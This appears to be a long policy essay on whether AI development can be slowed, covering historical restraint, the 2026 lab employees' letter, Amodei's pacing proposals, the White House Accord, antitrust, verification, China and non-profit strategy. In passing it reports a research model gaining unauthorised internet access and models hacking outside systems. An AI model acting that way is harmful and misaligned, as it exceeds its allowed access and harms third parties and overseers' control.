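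Norms among scientists are strongest when a field is small and young. AI research is neither, and Korzekwa doubts that a taboo could work on people who have already built careers in it. Many of them do want the option of going slower, but the July 2026 statement from laboratory employees, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reprinted, also said that each company was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

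| Condition | Past example | Generative AI in 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable substitutes | Coal and gas for nuclear power | Teachers and books can replace classroom chatbots, but nothing else offers employers cheap automation of many kinds of work |
| Visible facilities | Nuclear reactors | Data centres are easy to see, but their computations are not, and published weights can run elsewhere |
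| Norms among scientists | Taboo on geoengineering papers until 2006 | Laboratory employees asked for tools to slow development, while their companies continued it |
| Memorable accidents | Chernobyl and Fukushima | The Hugging Face break-in led OpenAI to pause training, but did far less damage |
| Regulators blamed more for harm than for delay | Review boards for medical trials | US officials suspended two Anthropic models but relented within weeks, and delay also exposes them to blame for helping China |
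| Learning lost when deployment stops | Reactor construction after 1970 | Laboratories can keep learning from unreleased models, but need sales to pay for computers |

Generative AI is more visible to some observers than to others. A school board knows what it buys, but an inspector outside a data centre cannot easily tell whether the computers inside are training a dangerous model or updating a search engine.

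The response to an accident is harder to predict. One death has been officially attributed to radiation from Fukushima, yet the accident led Germany to abandon nuclear power, while American opponents of nuclear power could not win a national ban even after a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The public's reaction depends on more than the number of victims, and AI Impacts thinks nuclear power's association with weapons made people fear it more. An AI accident could also lead a government to regulate the wrong thing.

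The biggest difference is how much of the value goes to the developer. The benefits of geoengineering would be spread across the world, and much of the benefit of nuclear power would be in public health, whereas AI companies charge their users directly. Korzekwa expected in 2023 that companies would find it easier to capture the value of AI than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, and Anthropic's revenue so far supports his prediction. AI companies also recover their costs sooner. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* estimates that a developer can train and release a system within a year and recover the cost a few years later, while a nuclear plant can take longer than that to build.

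### Whether restraint needs substitutes or slow gains

Determinists hold that restraint works only where people have a good substitute or would have to wait a long time for the gains. Nuclear power meets the first condition fairly well. Germany generated electricity from other fuels instead, although the smoke killed about a thousand people a year. Cloning meets the second condition.

Geoengineering does not fit either part well. It would cost much less than cutting emissions fast enough to avoid the same harm, and the particles would start cooling the planet within months or years. Challenge trials were expected to bring enormous gains within a year. Ordinary trials were a substitute, but if AI Impacts' estimate is right, waiting for them led to at least 20,000 additional deaths in the United States. If the sceptics are right, little was lost by waiting, and the case is weak evidence about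 restraint.

In both cases, nobody who held back lost ground to a rival. If one country had cooled the planet, the others would have enjoyed the lower temperatures too. No American vaccine company could gain an advantage by infecting volunteers without permission, because regulators could refuse to approve its vaccine. A better rule would therefore be that societies can resist even large, quick gains when those who refuse do not fall behind those who accept, or when an authority binds them all. This rule is close to Dafoe's account of how competition selects technologies, but it only partly supports determinism, because governments can create such an authority.

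Military technology is a harder test because a state that refuses a decisive weapon may lose a war. Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, and says they abandoned most of them. South Africa dismantled six finished bombs. A determinist can answer that many of these states had a powerful ally's protection, which was a kind of substitute for their own nuclear weapons, and that nine countries have such weapons today.

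Both sides are partly right, because restraint kept the number of nuclear powers far below what it might have been but did not keep nuclear weapons from existing. The value of partial restraint depends on the danger. Korzekwa points out that two nuclear plants produce roughly twice the waste of one, so preventing half of them prevents half the problem. Partial restraint is also worth having for AI harms that grow with use, such as pupils relying on chatbots to write their essays. But if a single AI system could threaten everyone, holding back most developers would not be enough.

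### Delay, limits and abandonment

There is strong historical evidence that societies can delay a technology. American encryption controls held for decades, and a norm among scientists kept geoengineering research small for about thirty years. Such delays can matter a great deal to people who need time to prepare, even if the technology eventually arrives.

The historical record also supports limits on use, which are often easier to maintain than a complete ban because they allow the most valued uses. Countries that forbid nuclear power still use radiation in hospitals. Review boards allow challenge trials for some diseases but not others. But limits usually apply only within one country, so Italy could refuse reactors while neighboring France depended on them.

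Permanent abandonment has much less support. Nobody can show that a choice is permanent while people can still reverse it, and even the Tokugawa ban, the longest case here, eventually ended. Cloning may prove to be an exception, but no rival has yet stood to profit greatly from breaking the rule against it. Barnett and colleagues therefore have good reason to doubt that societies can forgo a decisive technology for ever.

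Restraint can also weaken when the gains from a technology rise. Large technology companies now want nuclear power for their AI data centres, as Jamison (2026) describes in *America's AI Future Rests on Nuclear Power*, and the US government is speeding up approval of new plants. The AI Now Institute's *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations* objects that reactors often take ten to twenty years to develop and that the government is weakening safety oversight to speed them up.

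## Whether AI companies and states can slow down together

Past restraint lasted longest where those who held back did not fall behind, or where an authority required it of everyone. In the second half of 2026, the leading American AI companies asked for an arrangement of that kind. By December, some had paused parts of their work, but the companies had not announced any shared limit on how fast they would develop AI.

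### From the July letter to the November proposals

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July made a single request, that the US government back international work on the technology and rules that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Automated AI development means AI systems doing the research that produces their successors. The letter, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that the leading companies believe they could be close to this point and that nobody can predict exactly how much it would speed up progress. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

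The letter had 1,134 signatures at first, and the programmer Willison gives a count of 1,324. Besides Amodei and Pachocki, the signatories included Anthropic's co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark. They said competitive pressure kept each company from slowing on its own. The letter was less of a grassroots protest than the word "employees" suggests, since both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it and, according to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

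OpenAI then paused some of its training twice, and neither pause depended on a rival doing the same. On 18 August it announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, as Axios reported that month. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI says that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

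Amodei's first essay appeared between the two pauses. Amodei gave two reasons for wanting a slower pace. Since about the summer, AI had been speeding up its own development, and the Hugging Face break-in had convinced him that a more capable system with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can teach researchers a great deal, so he believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

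- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company lets them check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

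A company can take only the first step by itself, as Anthropic did. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) lists Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among the essay's supporters. Their support did not commit their companies to a date or a limit.

In November Amodei outlined a law for Congress with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and limits on the pace of the frontier as a whole. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop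 if it ever concluded otherwise.

The proposed wait would matter most if AI accelerates its own development. Suppose a laboratory could build a much stronger model every 30 days. With a 90-day wait after each one, the cycle would take 120 days, and the laboratory would build three models a year instead of twelve. If each model took a year to build, the same wait would lengthen the cycle by only a quarter. The effect would be smaller in both cases, because people and older models could keep working on the successor during the wait.

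### What the White House Accord requires

The year's only joint commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announces an executive order, issued the same day, that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, therefore read the term in the Accord's title as referring broadly to AI, not specifically to machines more intelligent than people.

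The Accord is two pages long, and one of them is for signatures. Trump published it on his social network, Truth Social. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Their leaders declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

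1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and after deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
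4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. For now the Accord creates no regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding".

None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. In November Amodei wrote that the Accord had advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. That somewhat overstates the similarity, because an auditor can check whether a company's controls work without being based there or seeing how it trains its models.

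The Accord also leaves each company to find its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) calls for rules that stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both writers work for firms that sell audits, so they would gain from stricter rules. But their worry is reasonable, since a company in a hurry has an incentive to hire the most lenient auditor it can find.

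Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the Accord as formalized industry self-regulation. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. On the day of the signing, OpenAI was in its second training pause but still unveiled many new products, including a personal assistant. During the presentation, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, an internal team of the kind the Accord asks for can do its job and still change nothing unless the board is willing to overrule the executives.

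### What was promised and what slowed

| Step | Whom it binds | Who checks | Effect on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| July letter | Nobody, since it is a request to the US government | Nobody | None |
| OpenAI's August pause | OpenAI | OpenAI announced it | Some training stopped for two weeks |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Anthropic, with a similar pilot at OpenAI from November | Outside experts whom the company admits | None directly |
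| Support from Altman, Hassabis and Musk | Nobody | Nobody | None |
| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI | OpenAI described it | Training of its strongest models stopped for 11 days |
| White House Accord | Six companies, morally | Internal team, outside auditor and board committee | None |
| Amodei's five principles | Nobody, unless Congress adopts them | Auditors and evaluators, if it does | None yet |

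OpenAI's two pauses lasted less than four weeks in total, and the delays Anthropic announced in November bound only Anthropic. Two months after calling for a slower pace, Amodei wrote that "everything is happening faster". OpenAI's pauses show that a leading laboratory can stop for a short time without its rivals' consent, but we can infer little from them about whether it could stop for a year.

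The steps that cover several companies are about auditing, and each step that stopped any training covered only one company. This matches the companies' earlier record of copying one another's safety practices while weakening their promises to pause.

### Competition law

Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging", and competition law is an obvious reason. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American companies to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually rule agreements between rivals to limit output illegal without considering whether they had good effects.

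Arguing that an agreement protects public safety may not shield it from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a professional society's rule against engineers bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety in that industry, and said such arguments should be made to Congress, which could grant an exemption.

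The government has also pursued companies for slowing down together. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and the companies settled. AI companies would argue that their agreement protects the public, whereas the carmakers' agreement harmed it, but they would have to make that argument to a court trained to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. Even an agreement to be more careful carries some legal risk. In 2019 the department investigated four carmakers that had accepted stricter emission limits than the Trump administration wanted, and it dropped the case the following year.

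Companies can probably share safety research and agree on how to test models without breaking antitrust law. A joint ceiling on capabilities, or an agreed date before which nobody trains a larger model, would put them at much greater risk of breaking it. The US government could remove this risk fairly easily. Under the Defense Production Act, for example, it can approve voluntary agreements between competitors and give them a defence against antitrust claims. It used that power for medical suppliers in 2020. So competition law is a serious barrier mainly when the government does not want the agreement.

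### Verification

Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but not what it is training or whether it already uses a stronger model internally for research. An agreement that covered only releases would therefore leave companies free to race in private, including on automated research, which was the subject of the July letter.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors examine the whole organisation, not just single products, including how it uses AI internally, protects its information and makes safety decisions. It proposes a scale of "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much an audit can establish. The lowest, AAL-1, would be the baseline for frontier AI, and the most advanced developers would aim for AAL-2 in the near term. The paper also calls for many more auditors, oversight of their work, and clear rules on liability. These are large gaps to fill, given that some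 AI companies say they may soon need a way to slow down.

Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace, and compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that the government requires banks to accept supervisors and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he argues that an evaluator earning a fifth of that would eventually apply for one, while an evaluator earning as much would depend on money from Anthropic's own backers. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books. He also quotes another critic's complaint that Anthropic could revoke any authority held over it by METR, the research organisation Amodei names as a possible evaluator.

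A law could address much of this by guaranteeing the evaluators' access and paying them from a levy on the industry, but it would not settle what they should measure. They can count chips or hours of computing fairly reliably, but a company can improve its models through better methods without using more chips or computing time. Tests of capability come closer to measuring what people fear, but companies that want to go faster will argue about every test.

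### Open-weight models

Days before the July letter, some of the same laboratories had signed a public statement supporting openness. Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign it. The company published its own position, which said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models but warned that people could misuse them for cyber or biological attacks.

Slowing AI development is hard to reconcile with supporting open models. If all the closed laboratories slowed down, developers of open models could catch up, and anyone with enough computers could then use those models to automate research. An agreement that left out open models might therefore gain only about as much time as it took those models to close the gap that existed when it began.

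A slowdown by the leading companies could gain more time if the developers of open models depend on them. Some of these developers train on the answers of stronger models, a technique called distillation, and Amodei wants a crackdown on companies that do this on an industrial scale. Developers that rely mainly on distillation will slow down when the leaders do, but those with their own researchers and chips will not. Outsiders can't easily tell how many there are of each.

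### China

The US and Chinese governments began to talk about the dangers of AI in 2026. In May, Trump said that he and President Xi Jinping had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails" on biological, nuclear, cyber and other matters, according to *President Trump’s AI Leadership is winning support* (Salvador, 2026), published by a think tank friendly to Trump. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* reports that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a planned protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. In his November essay, Amodei applauded the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report incidents.

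Terrorists and accidents threaten both governments, so each gains from these measures even if it distrusts the other. A limit on the pace of AI development is much harder to agree on, because each government would give up something it hopes to use against the other.

Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises the reasoning as being that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Both men support three bills to tighten the controls. The policy may give American companies room to slow down together without China's consent, but it gives China less reason to consent, since a limit agreed now would keep it in second place.

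MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of a draft treaty shows what a verified agreement between the United States and China might involve. The treaty would cover any cluster of computers with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which fit into two ordinary servers. The threshold is meant to stop anyone from training superintelligence while leaving most personal use alone. A technical body would track chips, evaluate models and police research. An executive council, at first just the two countries, would approve inspections at short notice and decide unanimously. On a plain reading, that would let either government veto an inspection of itself. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change important thresholds for up to 30 days without further approval.

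Such a low threshold makes cheating harder but the inspectors' job enormous. Nuclear inspectors look for rare materials in a few large plants, while AI inspectors would have to account for chips that businesses and universities all over the world already own.

### Opposition in the US government

The July letter asked for help from an administration that did not want to regulate the industry. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that, at the unveiling of the Accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump promised the same day not to "stifle" the technology and said AI firms should police themselves.

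This obstacle makes the others harder to overcome, because only the government can approve an exemption from competition law, guarantee evaluators their access, or negotiate with China. Yet the administration does intervene when it sees a threat to national security, as when officials ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its models. It seems to object to general rules for the industry, and a serious enough incident could change its mind. The Accord allows for that by referring to future laws.

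### How a law could remove the penalty for slowing alone

A careful company loses customers and investors to a careless one only while the careless one is free to go ahead. A law that binds both removes most of that disadvantage. In the prisoner's dilemma set out earlier, a fine of more than 2 units for racing would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did, so the companies would not need to trust each other.

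Members of Congress had put forward three major AI proposals by early December 2026, none of which was law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they would help a company that wants to slow down.

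| Proposal | Main difference | Help for a company that wants to slow down |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Stops a rival only if the regulator finds its model dangerous |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model | Keeps a hasty rival from selling first, but puts less pressure on what it trains and uses internally |
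| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft, one Republican backer) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for unintended harm to third parties, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow | Limits the race itself, and makes haste more expensive |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Amodei asked for, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. If he is right about how fast AI is now improving itself, the models the Act was written for would be several generations old by then. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September with a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, Reason reported in November.

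Unlike a speed limit, liability leaves the pace to the company and makes it pay for the harm it does. A company that skips tests to save time therefore risks paying more in damages later. Amodei wants to add regulation to existing liability, and Mowshowitz agrees that liability is not enough on its own. The threat of a lawsuit does least to deter the worst dangers, because a company cannot pay damages that exceed everything it owns.

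A federal law would not reach a laboratory in China that sells nothing in the United States. But much of the competitive pressure that American companies describe comes from one another, and Congress could relieve that part without a treaty.

### Whose interests a slowdown would serve

Critics from opposite sides suspect the companies' motives. Karpf thinks every part of Amodei's September plan benefits Anthropic, which was ahead at the time, and that Anthropic would revise any part that got in its way. Under the plan, the government would require everyone to run the tests that Anthropic already runs. Karpf would rather regulators enforce existing laws, and he cites Lina Khan, the former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argued that the agency could be much more aggressive. Sacks, who wants less regulation, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes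 the rules to suit itself.

Amodei had expected this criticism, and wrote in September that Anthropic had long argued for regulation even when people accused it of hype or of trying to capture the regulators. The details of his November proposal are a better defence. A company that wanted protection would ask Congress to override state laws and to shield companies that comply with federal law from lawsuits. Amodei instead wants federal law to be a minimum that states may exceed in most areas, and says that complying with it should not protect a company from liability.

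Altman said in July that pacing was in everyone's interest. In September he put off OpenAI's stock-market listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions", a step Karpf had faulted Amodei for not taking. But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, so the delay did not free it from pressure to grow.

Amodei promises time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". An equal wait for every company would provide that time, but the critics are right that it would also preserve the leader's advantage, whatever the intentions behind it. If the leader reaches a new level of capability in January and a rival reaches it in March, a 90-day wait for each leaves the leader two months ahead. That makes the plan acceptable to the leading company, whose consent matters most, but gives the others a reason to ask for different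 terms.

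## How beliefs about inevitability shape non-profit strategy

Non-profit organisations have small budgets, some public trust and the attention of their members, but they cannot pause a training run or pass laws to slow AI development. How they use the resources they have depends largely on which parts of AI's future they think people can still change.

### Adopting AI because it is here to stay

In *AI Can't Be Ignored* (2025), Brine, Wong and colleagues argue that AI is "here to stay" and that every non-profit will need to adopt it. They write for Bridgespan, a consultancy that advises non-profits on such decisions and so benefits when its clients take AI seriously. They say AI can do routine administration, which frees staff for other work. Non-profits have neglected technology for years because they lacked money for it, and Brine, Wong and colleagues expect this neglect to do more harm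 as AI improves. They hope that excitement about AI will persuade funders to pay for basics such as reliable data. They also warn that organisations that hesitate may fall behind their peers.

A charity can accept that AI is here to stay and still decide not to use it. The fear of falling behind is a better argument for using AI than its permanence, because charities compete for grants. But *Grassroots and non-profit perspectives on generative AI* (Ibison, Guler and colleagues, 2024) points out that the technology brings no extra funding into the sector. One charity may win more money by using AI to write more applications, but if they all do this, they divide the same money and funders have more to read. By contrast, a charity that uses AI to translate leaflets for its clients keeps that benefit when others do the same.

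Brine and colleagues allow for caution. They advise weighing savings, accuracy, privacy and fairness separately for each use, so a rough summary of an internal meeting needs less care than a tool that affects the public. They also quote Amy Sample Ward, head of the non-profit technology organisation NTEN, who tells charities to "question the hype".

Finally, they argue that non-profits can help to shape AI by engaging with it. But using AI does not seem to bring influence by itself. In research commissioned by the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a British anti-poverty charity, Ibison and colleagues found that 78 per cent of the organisations surveyed used generative AI. Yet 59 per cent took no part in the wider debate about it, often because they knew of no opportunity or nobody had asked them.

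### How non-profits use AI

CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society organisations, gives more recent figures from many countries in *Civil Society Deployment of AI*. Of the 293 organisations that answered its survey, 230 (about 78 per cent) used AI. More than half of those used it in very limited ways, mostly for research, and only 49 used it for a wide range of tasks. The 63 that did not use AI most often cited a lack of money and technical skill, so most of them were not refusing it on principle. However, nearly a third of all respondents named human rights or ethical worries as an obstacle.

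A Nigerian respondent whose organisation works with gay and transgender people feared that a leak of personal data could lead to deaths. Across the survey, 60 per cent worried about misinformation, 56 per cent about privacy and 44 per cent about depending on private companies in rich countries. But only 38 per cent of the organisations that used AI clearly said they tried to address its ethical risks. CIVICUS suggests that the rest may lack the expertise, or may use AI too little to have thought about the risks.

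*AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations* (Ali, Khan and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at how organisations decide, through interviews with 15 practitioners, 11 of them from environmental organisations. The practitioners' organisations readily used AI to summarise meetings and clean data, but kept it to small, supervised pilots in work such as wildlife monitoring and crisis response. Pilots often did not expand because leaders were sceptical, data was unusable, or staff feared depending on a supplier. Decisions tended to stall when efficiency conflicted with an organisation's values.

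Ali and colleagues conclude that adoption is "conditional rather than inevitable". Their interviews support this for the most sensitive work, but the phrase is partly a recommendation, since the researchers also say that organisations should adopt AI only where it serves their mission. They recruited people already involved in AI projects, so they did not hear from organisations that had rejected it. An organisation that delays its decision may also end up adopting AI anyway. Ibison and colleagues note that software companies build generative AI into programs that charities already use, so staff can start using it before anyone has agreed a policy. In their survey, 73 per cent of organisations had no policy.

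### Gifts from AI companies

AI companies are offering to supply the money and skills that non-profits need to use AI. Anthropic has announced Claude Corps, a $150 million programme of trained staff, grants and AI tools for non-profits, and OpenAI's foundation has committed a further $50 million to a fund for non-profits and other public service organisations that use AI. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, these offers come as the closure of USAID, the American aid agency, and other cuts have left non-profits struggling to meet demand.

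Donated software may read and store a charity's highly sensitive records, including accounts of rape, abuse and homelessness. A charity that reorganises its work around a free tool may also find it expensive to stop using it when the free period ends. The *Review* advises non-profits to insist on at least an equal say over the use of their data, and to plan how they would switch suppliers before accepting anything.

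It also suggests that they ask for more, such as shares in the company, subsidised permanent jobs for the visiting staff, and money for communities that data centres or job losses harm. Shares could give a charity income for decades, but they would also give it a financial reason to oppose a slowdown. That is a poor position for an organisation that may need to criticise the industry.

Lost independence is hard to document, because a charity that decides not to criticise a donor seldom records the decision. A charity that accepts a company's money may still criticise it, and one with many donors can risk offending one of them. But independent money is scarcer than company money. The European AI & Society Fund's *Shaping the AI debate* mentions pledges of €10 million from 18 partners for work on redirecting AI, a small fraction of what Anthropic alone is offering non-profits to use AI.

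### Refusing AI, and criticising it while using it

Some critics reject AI altogether. *How to be 'anti-AI' in the 21st century* (2025), a debate piece in the journal *Global Political Economy*, calls AI "irredeemably harmful, seemingly inevitable, yet open to contestation". If its harms are irredeemable, rules that make it a little safer mainly help it spread, and the consistent response is to refuse it. But this position has to hold for every use, including captions for deaf people and automatic translation, which small charities could not otherwise afford.

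Partial refusal is easier to defend. A Ugandan organisation that works on gender-based violence told CIVICUS that it keeps AI out of its main programmes because the tools do not understand local languages and culture, and a mistake could hurt somebody. The organisation could change its mind if the tools improved. It can also refuse fairly easily, since it is unlikely to lose clients to another charity that offers a chatbot.

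Groups that campaign against AI companies while using their products face a charge of hypocrisy. For *How are environmental non-governmental organizations setting the agenda on artificial intelligence governance?*, Low (2026) interviewed staff at environmental organisations and analysed eight reports and other publications. All the interviewees said their organisation had recently written rules for its own use of AI or was still writing them. Some hoped to build their public campaigns on this work. For example, an organisation that has tried to find out how much energy and water its AI use consumes will know what companies are failing to disclose.

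One of Low's interviewees raised a more practical danger. A group that relies on American technology companies could lose its tools if the US government labelled it a criminal organisation.

Hiding AI use probably harms a critic's standing more than the use itself does. In Ibison and colleagues' survey, only 15 per cent of organisations disclosed their use of generative AI. The others' caution is understandable, because disclosure can also hurt an organisation. A Sri Lankan respondent told CIVICUS that funders tend to reject proposals when they recognise AI's wording, even if the ideas came from people. But a campaigner can openly use a chatbot for translation while demanding stricter rules for its maker, much as a motorist can campaign for cleaner cars.

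### Seeking rules, alternatives and a say

Many organisations accept that AI will spread but think its form is still undecided, much as scholars in technology studies do. Ibison and colleagues want non-profits to help decide how AI is designed, used and governed, because these organisations know communities whose needs companies and officials may overlook. They cite the British government's AI safety summit of November 2023, which included only a few civil society organisations, nearly all of them AI specialists. More than 100 people signed an open letter objecting that the summit had marginalised the communities most affected by AI.

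Others ask governments for particular rules. CIVICUS's *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation* describes an appeal that the journalist Maria Ressa announced at the United Nations in September 2025. More than 200 prominent people urged governments to agree binding limits by 2026 on dangers such as autonomous weapons and engineered pandemics. In July 2026, according to Save the Children, a coalition of more than 50 organisations and experts asked governments for ten measures to make AI safe for children. People can support either appeal without believing that AI as a whole can be stopped.

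Non-profits also build alternatives. The Jordan Open Source Association created Nuha, an open model that detects hate speech against women in several Arabic dialects, and asked feminist organisations to help define the kinds of abuse it should recognise. The Arabic media outlet Raseef22 runs a chatbot on sexual health that needs no account and stores no personal details except the user's country. In CIVICUS's survey, 37 organisations had experience developing their own AI tools. These tools show that people can design AI around different priorities, though none competes with a frontier model.

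Larger alternatives need larger funders. Palfrey, who heads the MacArthur Foundation, describes one such funder, Current AI, a $400 million public-interest foundation that began at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Technology companies helped launch it alongside governments and philanthropies, so it is not entirely independent of the industry.

### Organising workers and communities

Organisations that blame concentrated power put less faith in persuading companies and instead try to give workers and communities enough bargaining power to refuse AI deployment. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the main American trade union federation, states in a supplement to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) that people must not "concede to the notion that AI adoption is inevitable". It wants stronger bargaining rights, a voice for workers in AI research, and governments that set a good example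 in what they buy.

A union can protect its members without preventing an invention. It can negotiate over when an employer introduces a system, what the system may decide and what happens to the people it replaces. This works best where the employer cannot easily lose business to a non-union competitor, as in a public hospital. Elsewhere, a contract may protect workers only until such a competitor undercuts their employer, which helps explain why the Institute also asks for laws that cover everyone.

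Groups in poorer countries see the same imbalance between nations. CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* reports on a joint statement to a UN meeting in July 2026 from two coalitions, with 45 and 26 member organisations. The coalitions said that a handful of American and Chinese companies controlled more than 90 per cent of the world's AI data centre capacity, and that AI was reinforcing "neocolonial" patterns of development.

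Environmental groups are joining this work, and Low finds that they use the idea of justice to connect campaigns on energy, climate and digital rights. However, they have few people to do this work. One interviewee, at an organisation with about 150 staff, was working on AI with one or two part-time colleagues and doubted that a group of six people could think about AI at all.

### Calls for a moratorium or a ban

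Organisations that fear the race itself want to stop it for everyone at once. On 29 September 2026, the day of the White House Accord, more than 60 civil society organisations and experts called jointly for an immediate global moratorium on frontier AI (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). The signatories ask governments to halt the development, financing and sale of frontier models and to start negotiating a binding treaty. They ask companies to stop developing, deploying and selling these models, and investors to pause financing them (full text in Media Rights Agenda, *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium*, 2026).

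The moratorium would last until five conditions were met:

1. Independent assessors certify advanced models before release, including ways to contain them and shut them down.
2. Companies disclose what they spend on development and on safety, along with serious incidents and failed tests.
3. Companies must look for and prevent harm to people and the environment throughout their supply chains, and their executives can face criminal liability.
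4. Governments prohibit capabilities that nobody can reliably control, such as self-improvement that could outrun attempts to contain it.
5. Governments strictly control the use of AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

The signatories treat the companies' support for a slower pace as an admission that safeguards have fallen behind. But they want something quite different from Amodei's proposals, which would let development continue at a limited speed. They say companies have returned to full speed after every warning, so voluntary promises are not enough.

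The call is vague about what it would stop. It defines frontier AI as advanced or autonomous models that could cause severe or widespread harm, but gives no threshold that an inspector could measure, whereas MIRI's draft treaty uses chip counts. Interpreted strictly, the call might take many of today's most popular products off the market, and the conditions for lifting the halt are demanding enough that it could last for many years.

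The order of steps is also a problem. The signatories want governments to halt development immediately and negotiate afterwards. In the stag hunt described earlier, each side holds back once it has good evidence that the others will. A government that followed this call exactly would have to stop before it had that evidence. The demand may still be useful as an opening position, since campaigners rarely get everything they ask for.

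Other groups have narrower aims. PauseAI, a volunteer movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023, holds protests and wants a treaty to halt the training of the most powerful general AI systems. ControlAI, a non-profit that began in Britain, focuses on persuading legislators to ban superintelligence. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* gathers signatures for a global slowdown through international agreements, backed by online video makers who claim more than 300 million combined subscribers. The Center for AI Safety plans to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

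### When warnings discourage people

Campaigners who try to frighten people into action by describing a reckless AI race may also convince them that nobody can stop it. Governments already use the race as a reason to continue. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that when President Trump was asked in September about a slowdown, he replied that "whoever wins AI, wins". One of Low's interviewees said that European governments had tied their industrial policy so closely to data centres that it was hard even to ask whether society needed so much computing.

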